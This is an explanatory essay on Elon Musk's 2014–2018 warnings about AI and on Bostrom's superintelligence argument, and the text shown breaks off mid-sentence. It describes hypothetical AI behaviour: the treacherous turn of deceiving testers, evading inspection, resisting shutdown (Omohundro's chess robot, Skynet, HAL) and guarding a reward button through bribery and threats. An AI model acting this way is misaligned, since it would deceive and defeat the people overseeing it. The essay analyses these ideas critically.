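# Elon Musk's arguments about the danger of AI and his calls to regulate it, 2014 to 2018

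## The argument about superintelligence that Musk took up

Between 2014 and 2018, Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or subject it to permanent rule. He also asked governments to start overseeing the technology, which was unusual for a technology executive. During the same years he co-founded OpenAI, a research laboratory, and Neuralink, a maker of brain implants, and presented both as partial answers to the danger. His fame brought the idea of an AI catastrophe to people whom the academics who developed it had never reached.

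Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers had worked on the argument behind Musk's warnings for half a century before he took it up. Its fullest statement, *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in July 2014, a month before Musk recommended it on Twitter. Bostrom was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom leaves aside whether a superintelligence would be conscious because he is concerned with what it would do.

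### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest part of the argument is the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, gave it its classic form in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

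Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Turing, in 1951, expected machines to take control at some stage. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet he opened his 1965 paper hopefully, declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good now thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

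Good's famous passage does not explain why a machine might harm its makers. Two American writers supplied much of the explanation in 2007. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist without a university post, who argued in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a machine need not be malicious to harm people (Yudkowsky 2007). He described a machine that neither loves nor hates people but takes them apart because it has another use for their atoms.

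In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) concluded that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract those tendencies. His example was a robot that only plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that letting itself be switched off would be a very bad move by the robot's own scoring, because it would win no more games. He expected such a robot to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources to serve its chess goal.

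### The ten premises

Bostrom combined these pieces with an account of strategy, covering who would build the machine, how far ahead of their rivals they would be, and what they could do about the danger beforehand. He did not number the steps of his argument, but there are ten if the strategic chapters are included.

1. Machines can surpass people in general intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so the thing is possible, though Bostrom warns that this tells us little about how hard it is for engineers. He also counts several routes, among them AI software, computer emulation of scanned brains and genetic enhancement, and a dead end on one leaves the others open.

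2. The takeoff may be fast. "Takeoff" is Bostrom's word for the passage from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability, which might take decades, months or, at the extreme, minutes. In a fast takeoff, he writes, nobody need notice anything unusual before the game is lost.

3. Intelligence and goals are independent. Under this claim, the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples are a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

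4. Different goals lead to the same means. This is instrumental convergence: whatever an agent finally wants, it will probably get more of it by staying in existence, keeping its goals intact, becoming cleverer and gathering resources. A machine that calculates the digits of pi could always use more computers, and human beings consist of usable matter.

5. Goals are hard to specify. Bostrom calls the typical failure perverse instantiation, in which a machine fulfils its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted. Told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into permanent grins; told to make them happy, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

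6. Testing and confinement can fail. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. A sealed test environment gives little protection against this, because good behaviour is how a friendly or an unfriendly system would get out.

7. The leader may come to dominate the world. Bostrom's term for a sufficient lead is a decisive strategic advantage, and he expects a superintelligence that had one to form a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a machine. He compares the position with the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which the United States did not use in this way.

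8. Races erode caution. Bostrom models a contest in which every precaution slows a team down. If the teams are equally capable, the least careful one wins, so each has reason to take no precautions at all.

9. The first failure may be final. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from replacing it or correcting it. The number of such failures in history, Bostrom observes, will therefore be either zero or one.

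10. The remedy is research on control before the machine exists, with developers collaborating so that none has to hurry. Bostrom opens with a fable in which sparrows fly off to find an owl's egg, meaning to learn owl-taming afterwards, while two or three stay behind to work on the taming. He dedicates the book to the one sparrow who objected and to his followers.

### Where the argument is strong and where it strains

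Bostrom reduces his core argument to three claims: the first superintelligence may gain a decisive lead, it may have almost any goal, and it will probably seek resources whatever its goal is. From these he infers that extinction is a plausible default outcome. He admits that the argument leaves some questions open, and he writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

Much depends on speed. Bostrom expresses it as a ratio:

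$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{Optimization power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could collapse at the critical moment if researchers found one key insight they had been missing. Optimization power could also leap after what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. People might misjudge how close that moment was. He borrows Yudkowsky's idea that a village idiot and Einstein seem far apart only to other humans. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees they are close together, and a machine could pass from one to the other quickly.

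Bostrom calls his formula merely qualitative, and nobody has units for design effort or intelligence. He also concedes that no change this large has ever happened this fast outside myth and religion. A reader who thinks each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to find can accept the formula and still expect a slow takeoff.

Whether one project could become dominant depends on how long takeoff lasts. Bostrom examines six technologies that the superpowers raced for in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and finds that the laggard followed between one and sixty months behind. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. But if it lasts a year, with nine months needed to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, an ordinary lead of six months would be decisive, because the leader would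 finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so a critic can accept it while denying that any engineer would build a machine devoted to calculating pi. Bostrom answers that a program that counts digits is easy to write and one that measures human flourishing is very hard, so a builder in a hurry will choose a simple goal. Omohundro's example of a chess robot shows how a small mistake in specifying a goal can defeat its purpose. If the designers tell the robot to maximise the number in its internal record of games won, it can increase that number without playing chess.

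Bostrom illustrates the treacherous turn with a story. Over some decades, AI comes to operate trains, cars and military drones. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck crash and a drone strike on civilians, and each time the fix is a more intelligent system. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. When a project approaches general intelligence and its tests go very well, the few people still worried have a long record of false alarms.

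Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014) calls this chapter the most important in the book, but puts ironic quotation marks around "interesting" when describing the form of its reasoning. The irony is understandable, because if a dangerous system and a safe one would pass the same tests, passing them is no evidence of safety, and it is hard to say what would be. Bostrom considers inspecting the system's code and inner workings, but adds that a clever enough machine would suspect it was being watched and adjust its thinking. This makes the premise very difficult to refute, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting it. The argument still supports a more modest point, that good conduct from a system that cannot yet get away with anything else is little evidence of what it will do when it can.

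### Regulation, openness and brain implants

Musk later called for a regulator, backed a laboratory that promised open research, and proposed connecting human brains to computers. Bostrom's book offers little support for any of the three.

Bostrom discusses government control mostly as a forecast. He expects a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to takeoff. If political elites became convinced of the risk, they might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. But he doubts that they would see a takeoff coming. AI research needs only a personal computer, whereas brain emulation needs laboratories full of equipment, and a secret project could be disguised as ordinary software development. Most capable researchers could be identified from their papers, degrees and conference talks. Even so, industry might lobby against the warnings, and respectable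 scientists might avoid the subject because of the people associated with it.

A slow takeoff would give governments time to train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties, while a fast one would limit them to what they had already prepared. In the story of the driverless truck, some people call for tighter regulation after the accidents, but this changes nothing important because people draw the wrong lesson from the accidents. Bostrom's recommendations concern research and building a community able to act on it. He also sees a role for private campaigners, who he says have the most influence while large powers remain oblivious, or when early efforts shape whether and in what spirit those powers become involved. Musk's later lobbying fits that description well.

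Bostrom's remarks on openness are brief and wary. He writes that if he had had a blueprint for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, he "most certainly would not have published it in a book". He also reasons that a small group or a lone programmer is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier progress is available in the open literature or as open-source software. His own analysis contains part of the case for openness, since a leader struggles to keep a large lead when followers can easily copy its ideas. Publication might therefore make a single dominant project less likely. But it would do so by bringing the competitors level, and in his model of a race, safety fares worst when competitors are level.

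Bostrom concludes that brain–computer interfaces look unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implanted electrodes can cause infection and haemorrhage, and in one study patients with implants for Parkinson's disease did worse than a control group on verbal fluency and memory. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to accept such risks, and Bostrom does not find one. The retina already takes in nearly 10 million bits a second, and thought is limited by how quickly the brain can interpret data. A faster connection would not help unless somebody also upgraded the parts of the brain that do the interpreting, which make up almost all of it. An artificial replacement for the whole brain would be AGI, which he notes could run just as well on a computer outside the skull.

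Implants that send information out of the brain would also offer little benefit. An implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software already do. Transferring thoughts directly between two people is hard because each brain stores concepts in its own way, so a device that translated between them would need something close to human-level AI.

Bostrom concedes that brain implants have some promise. Researchers had built an implant that improved rats' performance on a simple memory task beyond its normal level, and a brain might gradually learn to use a permanent connection, as an infant learns to use its eyes. But even if implants became easy, he expects that most of the combined system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer part. This is the harder objection for anyone who hopes that implants will let people keep pace with AI,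 because it applies even if the surgery works.

### AI in 2014, and Musk's stakes in it

The AI systems of 2014 were very different from this. Deep learning, the method then making headlines, uses neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units whose connections adjust as they process examples. These networks had recently become much better at recognising images and speech, but each system still did only one kind of task. Bostrom judged that essentially all the AI in use was narrow in this way, from spam filters and route-finders to the Google search engine, which he thought was arguably the greatest AI system yet. Go programs played like very strong amateurs, and he guessed that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Less than two years after the book came out, AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players alive.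 Bostrom reported surveys in which the median expert put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He thought these figures gave too little probability to later dates. He wrote in the preface that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Musk had a closer view of the field than most of Bostrom's readers. He had invested in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 with the declared aim of building general intelligence. Google bought the company in January 2014. At the time, its best-known program had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, but it had to learn each game from scratch. In March 2014 Musk also joined a 40-million-dollar investment round in Vicarious, a Californian start-up whose stated ambition, as Barrat quotes it, was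 to build "Software that Thinks and Learns Like a Human". That June he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in both companies to keep an eye on AI rather than for the return, because he thought the outcome might be dangerous.

That account of his motive rests on his own word, but there is other evidence of his contact with the people involved. In the acknowledgements to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks Musk for extensive discussions, in a list that also includes Hassabis and Legg. Before the book was published, Musk had talked with Bostrom, the argument's main author, and had owned part of a company trying to build superintelligence.

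## August 2014: Bostrom's book and the comparison with nuclear weapons

On 17 June 2014, seven weeks before he recommended Bostrom's book, Musk tried to explain his worry about AI on CNBC but gave little detail. Julia Boorstin and Kelly Evans were interviewing him about SpaceX, which the channel had just put at the top of its Disruptor 50, an annual list of companies. Glenn Beck (2014), an American radio host, published part of the transcript because the exchange alarmed him. Boorstin asked why Musk, who made almost no investments outside his own companies, had bought into Vicarious. He answered that he wanted to watch the field, and that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". Evans interrupted to ask how it was dangerous, and he mentioned films "like Terminator". When she asked which dangers anyone could do something about, he replied, "I don't know."

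His next remark came closer to an argument. He pointed out that the people who built the AI in *The Terminator* had not expected things to end as they did, and compared this to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. His point was that builders can cause a disaster they never intended, but he did not explain how. The 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2*, contains an explanation. When the operators of Skynet, a military computer network, try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia because the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Skynet resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which also resists being switched off.

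Musk spoke in the same interview about settling Mars, which he regarded as insurance against extinction on Earth. TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that he hoped to land the first people there in 10 to 12 years and eventually build a self-sustaining city. Evans asked, half joking, whether people could flee there from a hostile AI. Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," according to Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014).

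He may have got that answer from Hassabis. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk told Hassabis in 2012 that a Martian colony could restart civilisation after a catastrophe, and Hassabis replied that a superintelligent AI could follow people there. The essay appeared more than a decade later and gives the wrong date for OpenAI's founding, so the details are uncertain. If the story is right, Musk had given up Mars as a refuge from AI two years before *Superintelligence* came out.

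### The weekend of the tweets

In a tweet dated 3 August 2014, Musk wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading, that "we need to be super careful with AI", and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* places the tweet on Saturday, 2 August. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Musk had read the book, which was not due out in the United States until 1 September.

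In a second tweet, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". That weekend he also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book for a general audience by the documentary maker James Barrat, who based much of his case on Omohundro's drives. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* quotes Barrat's conclusion that a self-improving, goal-seeking system will go to lengths "we'd deem ridiculous" unless its makers meticulously instruct it not to.

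Musk had about a million followers at the time, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported thousands of retweets and favourites for the nuclear comparison. Journalists quickly recast it in more familiar terms. Pasick's headline was about robots, which Musk had not mentioned, although the article explained Bostrom's reasoning well. Scripps News concluded that Musk foresaw either a war with robots, as in *The Terminator*, or people enslaved as batteries, as in *The Matrix*, though neither idea is in the tweets.

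### What a boot loader does

A boot loader is a small program that runs when someone turns on a computer. The operating system, the large program that makes the computer useful, cannot start itself, so the boot loader copies it from storage into memory, starts it and hands over control. Arena notes that the boot loader usually stays on the machine afterwards but no longer does anything.

Comparing people to a boot loader implies that digital minds could appear only after biological creatures had built them, since silicon chips do not evolve. It also implies that once those minds were running, they would need nothing more from their makers. The word "just" adds that starting them would be humanity's whole part in history. The comparison does not require the machines to kill anyone, because people might survive as the boot loader does, with no say in what happens next.

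Bostrom makes a similar comparison in his preface, saying that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In Musk's image, though, the weaker party builds the stronger one. Bostrom regards this as humanity's one advantage, because the builders could in principle make a superintelligence that protects human values. Musk's tweet is gloomier on this point than the book he was recommending, because a boot loader cannot choose which operating system it starts.

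Some people would not see the handover as a loss. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist then working at Google, described people and their technology as a single civilisation that was already extending itself, so on his view there is no second party to take over. Several journalists presented him as Musk's opposite. Musk clearly disagreed with this view in 2014, because he hoped the image was wrong. He repeated the image in April 2025 without expressing that hope.

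### From *The Terminator* to *Superintelligence*

In June, Musk talked on CNBC about "artificial intelligence" and cited a film. By August he was writing on Twitter about "digital superintelligence", citing a work of philosophy and comparing the danger with that of nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's book probably accounts for Musk's new vocabulary, but it is unlikely to have caused his worry, which he already had in June. Bostrom's acknowledgement of their discussions shows that Musk knew at least some of the argument before publication, and he may also have read Barrat by then. Some of the apparent change may only be the difference between a live interview and a written message. The CNBC interviewers cut him off three times, once just after he said "we need to", whereas on Twitter he could choose his words.

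Musk's ideas about a remedy hardly changed. In June he did not know what anyone could do, and in August he recommended being "super careful" without saying who should do what. His tweet did not mention Bostrom's proposals, which included research on control and collaboration among developers.

The claim that the boot-loader outcome was "increasingly probable" did not come from the book either. In his preface Bostrom says it is only "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive this century, and he disclaims any precise prediction. He does not argue that the chance was rising in 2014. Musk was more likely relying on what he had seen as an investor in DeepMind.

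### What "more dangerous" could mean

The comparison with nuclear weapons could mean that the worst AI disaster would be larger than a nuclear war, that an AI disaster is more likely, or that one is harder to prevent. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

AI's worst case is arguably larger than that of nuclear weapons. A full nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity through blast, fire and then famine, but most estimates leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom's worst case leaves either nobody or people who can never regain control. A machine that could seize existing arsenals or trick its way into them could also start a full nuclear war, as Skynet did. All this assumes that the machine has the powers Bostrom describes. His thesis that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome also depends on an intelligence explosion, which *Nick Bostrom's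 "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, lists as "a serious possibility".

That wording does not support a claim about overall likelihood. Comparing the odds with those of nuclear war would require the chances that somebody builds a superintelligence, that it gains a decisive lead, and that its goals are then harmful. Bostrom gives no figure for all three together. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had already destroyed two cities, and thousands existed in 2014. Some press coverage hid this difference. The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* reported that 90 per cent of top researchers expected human-level AI between 2075 and 2090. The 90 per cent in Bostrom's surveys was the median expert's confidence that it would arrive by 2075, not the share of researchers who agreed.

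Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in how people can control them. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and take industrial plants to produce. Inspectors can look for these plants, and governments can make treaties about them. Ord (2022), a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, sets out the scientific, engineering and political requirements for an atomic bomb and gives numerous examples of countries that failed to meet them. AI in 2014 had no equivalent bottleneck, and anyone could copy a finished program for almost nothing. Businesses also wanted better AI but had no use for warheads. The contrast in materials has weakened since then, because the most powerful AI systems now need data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a programmer's personal computer.

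A warhead also does nothing until somebody launches it, and its owners can take it apart. Pasick quotes an example by Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's, that shows how an AI might differ. Engineers build a system that only answers questions, and press a button to reward it for each correct answer. Its goal is to maximise the number of presses over the entire future. If it became clever enough, it might bribe or threaten someone into building it a factory. It could then turn much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as possible. Next it would rank possible threats to the button, with people near the top and asteroids further down. The danger comes from the system protecting its reward, even though the engineers never build a weapon.

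The nuclear record is only partly reassuring, however. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had to give up their veto on nuclear matters. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In the meantime, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann had argued for preventive war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970. Governments had time to build their controls slowly because the early failures were not fatal. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence might not allow as much time.

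Readers of the book disagreed about how dominant the first nuclear power was. In a discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group, one participant thought the United States could have ruled the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world in this way, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. The doubters' points are a reason not to assume that a new technology, however destructive, gives lasting power to whoever has it first.

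Bostrom's book therefore best supports the claim about control. It supports the larger worst case if the reader accepts the machine's powers, but it does not establish a higher probability. Bostrom's own bomb image is consistent with this. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes him as writing that, faced with an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The children can hear faint ticking but do not know when the bomb will go off. The image is mainly about ignorance and poor handling, and it would work with a bomb of any size. Musk's "potentially" also fits this more cautious reading, but in 2018 he left the word out and called AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

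### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the three meanings come apart. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause gives the expected loss:

$$\text{Expected loss} = \text{probability} \times \text{deaths}$$

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks. They use the 2014 world population of about 7.2 billion. Suppose that without any safeguards there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, and a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose also that treaties, inspections and hotlines cut the nuclear risk by four fifths, but that nobody has found a safeguard that works on a superintelligence.

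| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, no safeguards | 10% | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Nuclear war, with safeguards | 2% | 2 billion | 40 million |
| AI catastrophe, no working safeguards | 1% | 7.2 billion | 72 million |

On these numbers, AI always has the larger worst case and the lower probability. Without safeguards, nuclear war has almost three times the expected loss of AI. With safeguards, AI has the higher expected loss, even though its own figures stay the same, because people can control the nuclear danger but not the danger from AI.

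The result depends on the probabilities assumed and on whose lives count. With nuclear safeguards in place, AI has the higher expected loss only if its probability exceeds about 0.56 per cent, and nobody in 2014 could have told 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent. If the 50 billion future lives that extinction might prevent are counted as losses, the expected loss from AI rises to 572 million, well above that from nuclear war even without safeguards. Many people who write about existential risk reason this way, but philosophers disagree about whether failing to create people is a loss to anyone.

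### The objection that AI was narrow

Researchers who rejected Musk's warning usually argued from the systems they worked on, which they knew to be narrow. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* discussed this objection with Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, and with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Musk had invested in Vicarious, and George doubted his warning.

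Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes a critic who argued that an extraordinary claim about machines with "demonic powers" requires extraordinary evidence, especially when researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence at all. The critic agreed that it was time to take the ethical and policy questions seriously.

This objection especially weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible, physicists had already split uranium atoms and detected the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction. They did not know whether a bomb would work, but they could reason from measurements. In 2014 nobody had observed a machine improving its own intelligence in the way an intelligence explosion requires, and Bostrom's formula for the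 speed of the explosion had no units.

The cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had replied to this kind of doubt three months before Musk's tweets. Their article in The Independent on 1 May 2014, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by a film in which a dying scientist's mind becomes a superintelligent computer. They warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

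They argued that no physical law prevents particles from forming a better computer than the human brain, and that Good's process of repeated self-improvement might follow. Such a system could out-invent researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people do not understand. They mentioned self-driving cars and digital assistants such as Siri only as signs of a race in which investment was growing quickly. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, while in the long term it depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". A bomb raises the first problem, and Dewey's question-answering machine raises the second.

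They then asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply, "OK, call us when you get here", yet they thought humanity was treating AI in roughly this way. Little serious research on the problem was going on outside four small non-profit institutes.

The comparison assumes part of what was in dispute. An alien message would be evidence that the aliens were coming, whereas the absence of a physical barrier shows only that superhuman machines are possible. The argument for research still holds, because research is cheap. Even if the chance of catastrophe in the example above were 0.01 per cent, the expected loss would be 720,000 lives, enough to justify several more institutes. But a critic can fairly answer that multiplying a made-up probability by the whole human population will justify almost any precaution,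 so the quality of the evidence still matters. The argument is stronger as a case for studying the problem than as support for Musk's ranking of AI above nuclear weapons.

Musk answered the objection about narrow AI that November, in a comment on edge.org that was later removed. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text. He wrote, "I'm not referring to narrow AI", and claimed that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. He thought there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Readers had reason to think he might know something they didn't, but they couldn't check it. The five years passed without a disaster of the kind he feared, although general-purpose systems later arrived sooner than many of his critics had expected.

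Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had also invested in Vicarious and thought Musk was being alarmist. He invited Musk to a dinner on 19 November 2014 at which Facebook's AI researchers tried and failed to change Musk's mind (Metz, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018).

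## October 2014: "summoning the demon" at MIT

Musk made his best-known remark about AI less than four weeks before that dinner, on 24 October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The department of aeronautics and astronautics was finishing a three-day centenary celebration, and its head, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him on stage, mostly about rockets and Mars. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* reported his plan to land a booster on a floating platform that December and his description of a Mars colony as "insurance" against extinction on Earth, but did not mention AI.

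### The exchange

AI came up about 1 hour and 7 minutes into the recording, near the end of the audience's questions. Vice reported that people had already asked about mining the Moon and private corps of astronauts. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has the fullest transcript of the exchange. An audience member who thought AI might be the biggest game-changer ever asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was close to being ready for "primetime".

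Musk answered only the general question. He said people should be very careful with AI, and guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was "increasingly inclined" to favour some oversight by regulators, perhaps "at the national and international level", so that nobody did "something very foolish". Then he said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but can't.

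The questioner asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, referring to the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL would be easy, because the AI he had in mind was much more complex and would make HAL look like "a puppy dog".

A woman then asked about SpaceX and telecommunications, and Musk had to ask her to repeat the question. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* claimed that he could not concentrate for a few minutes. The article quotes him as explaining that he had been "thinking about the AI thing for a second".

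Press transcripts differ in small ways. The magician's plan "doesn't work out" in The Daily Dot's version and "didn't work out" in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, quotes Musk as saying that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight, which would make the idea the scientists' rather than his own. The Daily Dot has "I'm increasingly inclined to think", as does Live Science, whose reporter photographed him at the event. The second wording is almost certainly right, since the two phrases sound alike and the best-known scientists to raise the alarm that year, Hawking and his co-authors, had asked for research rather than regulation.

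The phrase "existential threat" came from people Musk already knew. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University noted that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier. People in that field use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild would not count. If Musk was using the phrase in this strict sense, his ranking at MIT is easier to defend than his August comparison with nuclear weapons, because AI could rank first even if nuclear war were the likelier disaster. Toby Ord later made a similar ranking in *The Precipice* (2020), where he guessed that the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years was one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war.

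### "Some regulatory oversight"

In August, Musk had only urged care with AI. His answer at MIT was his first clear public call for governments to act, though he hedged it heavily. Journalists left out the hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, and Vice credited him with proposing a regulatory body, but he had mentioned neither.

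Musk did not say who should oversee whom, what the overseers should look for, or what they could forbid. Vice compared his idea with that of Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who had also called for an oversight commission. Calo was thinking mainly of robots, drones and driverless cars, which a commission could inspect and test, whereas a regulator for superintelligence could have inspected only research groups in 2014.

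Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* quotes Musk's sentence alongside an Oxford team's warning that neither "some international regulatory regime" nor its own creators could easily control an extreme intelligence. The two positions are compatible if regulators oversee the builders before the machine exists, since the Oxford team's warning applies to controlling it afterward. Musk's demand therefore makes most sense as a call for early regulation, though he did not say so at MIT. He made the point about timing explicitly in 2017.

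### What the demon adds and what it leaves out

The magician in these stories draws a pentagram to hold the demon in, keeps holy water in case it gets out, and goes ahead because he trusts these precautions. Musk was criticising the confidence of people who know there is a danger and think they have dealt with it. The pentagram corresponds roughly to the sealed test environment that Bostrom distrusts, and the holy water to an off switch. Both the magician and the AI developer have to design restraints for something stronger than they are, whose abilities they can only guess at.

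The stories are very weak evidence, because storytellers prefer tales in which the magician fails to control the demon. Engineers have learned to contain steam boilers, high voltages and nuclear reactors, often by studying what went wrong. SpaceX also learned from failure. Its first three Falcon 1 rockets failed before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. The demon comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks, as Bostrom does, that the first serious failure with AI could be the last. Musk relied on that premise at MIT without stating it.

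The image is also misleading about motive, because a demon intends harm. The academic argument requires only a machine that has some other goal and would use the things people depend on to pursue it. Vice reported that Dewey, the Oxford researcher who imagined the machine guarding its reward button, called this "extinction by side-effect". Unlike a demon, whose character is set before anyone summons it, a machine has goals that depend on how people build and train it, and Bostrom's hope of a good outcome rests on that.

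Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" would have suited Musk's purpose better. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but has forgotten the word that stops it. The broom, which has no ill will, keeps doing what he told it to do until the house floods.

The demon story fits a ban on AI better than it fits Musk's proposal or Bostrom's. Taken literally, it implies that nobody should summon demons at all, and Musk asked for much less than that. Bostrom proposed research on control, which is like looking for a better pentagram, and the story gives no reason to expect that anyone will find one.

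HAL is closer to the academic argument than the demon is. It turns on the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. Disconnection would endanger the mission, so HAL protects itself to complete its task, like Omohundro's chess robot. But the last astronaut gets into its memory room and disconnects it by hand, which is presumably why Musk thought HAL would be easy.

### The spam filter

On 8 October 2014, sixteen days before he spoke at MIT, Musk explained how a harmless purpose could lead to disaster. Walter Isaacson was interviewing him at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, quotes him as worrying about a machine capable of "recursive self-improvement" that had a harmful "utility function". A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the machine acts to get the highest score it can. Musk's example was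 a program for getting rid of junk email that concludes the best method is to get rid of people. The audience laughed, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Could Delete Humans Like Spam Email*.

This is a case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. A little notation makes the reasoning clearer. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the filter, and $S(a)$ the amount of spam left in the world after action $a$. The filter chooses

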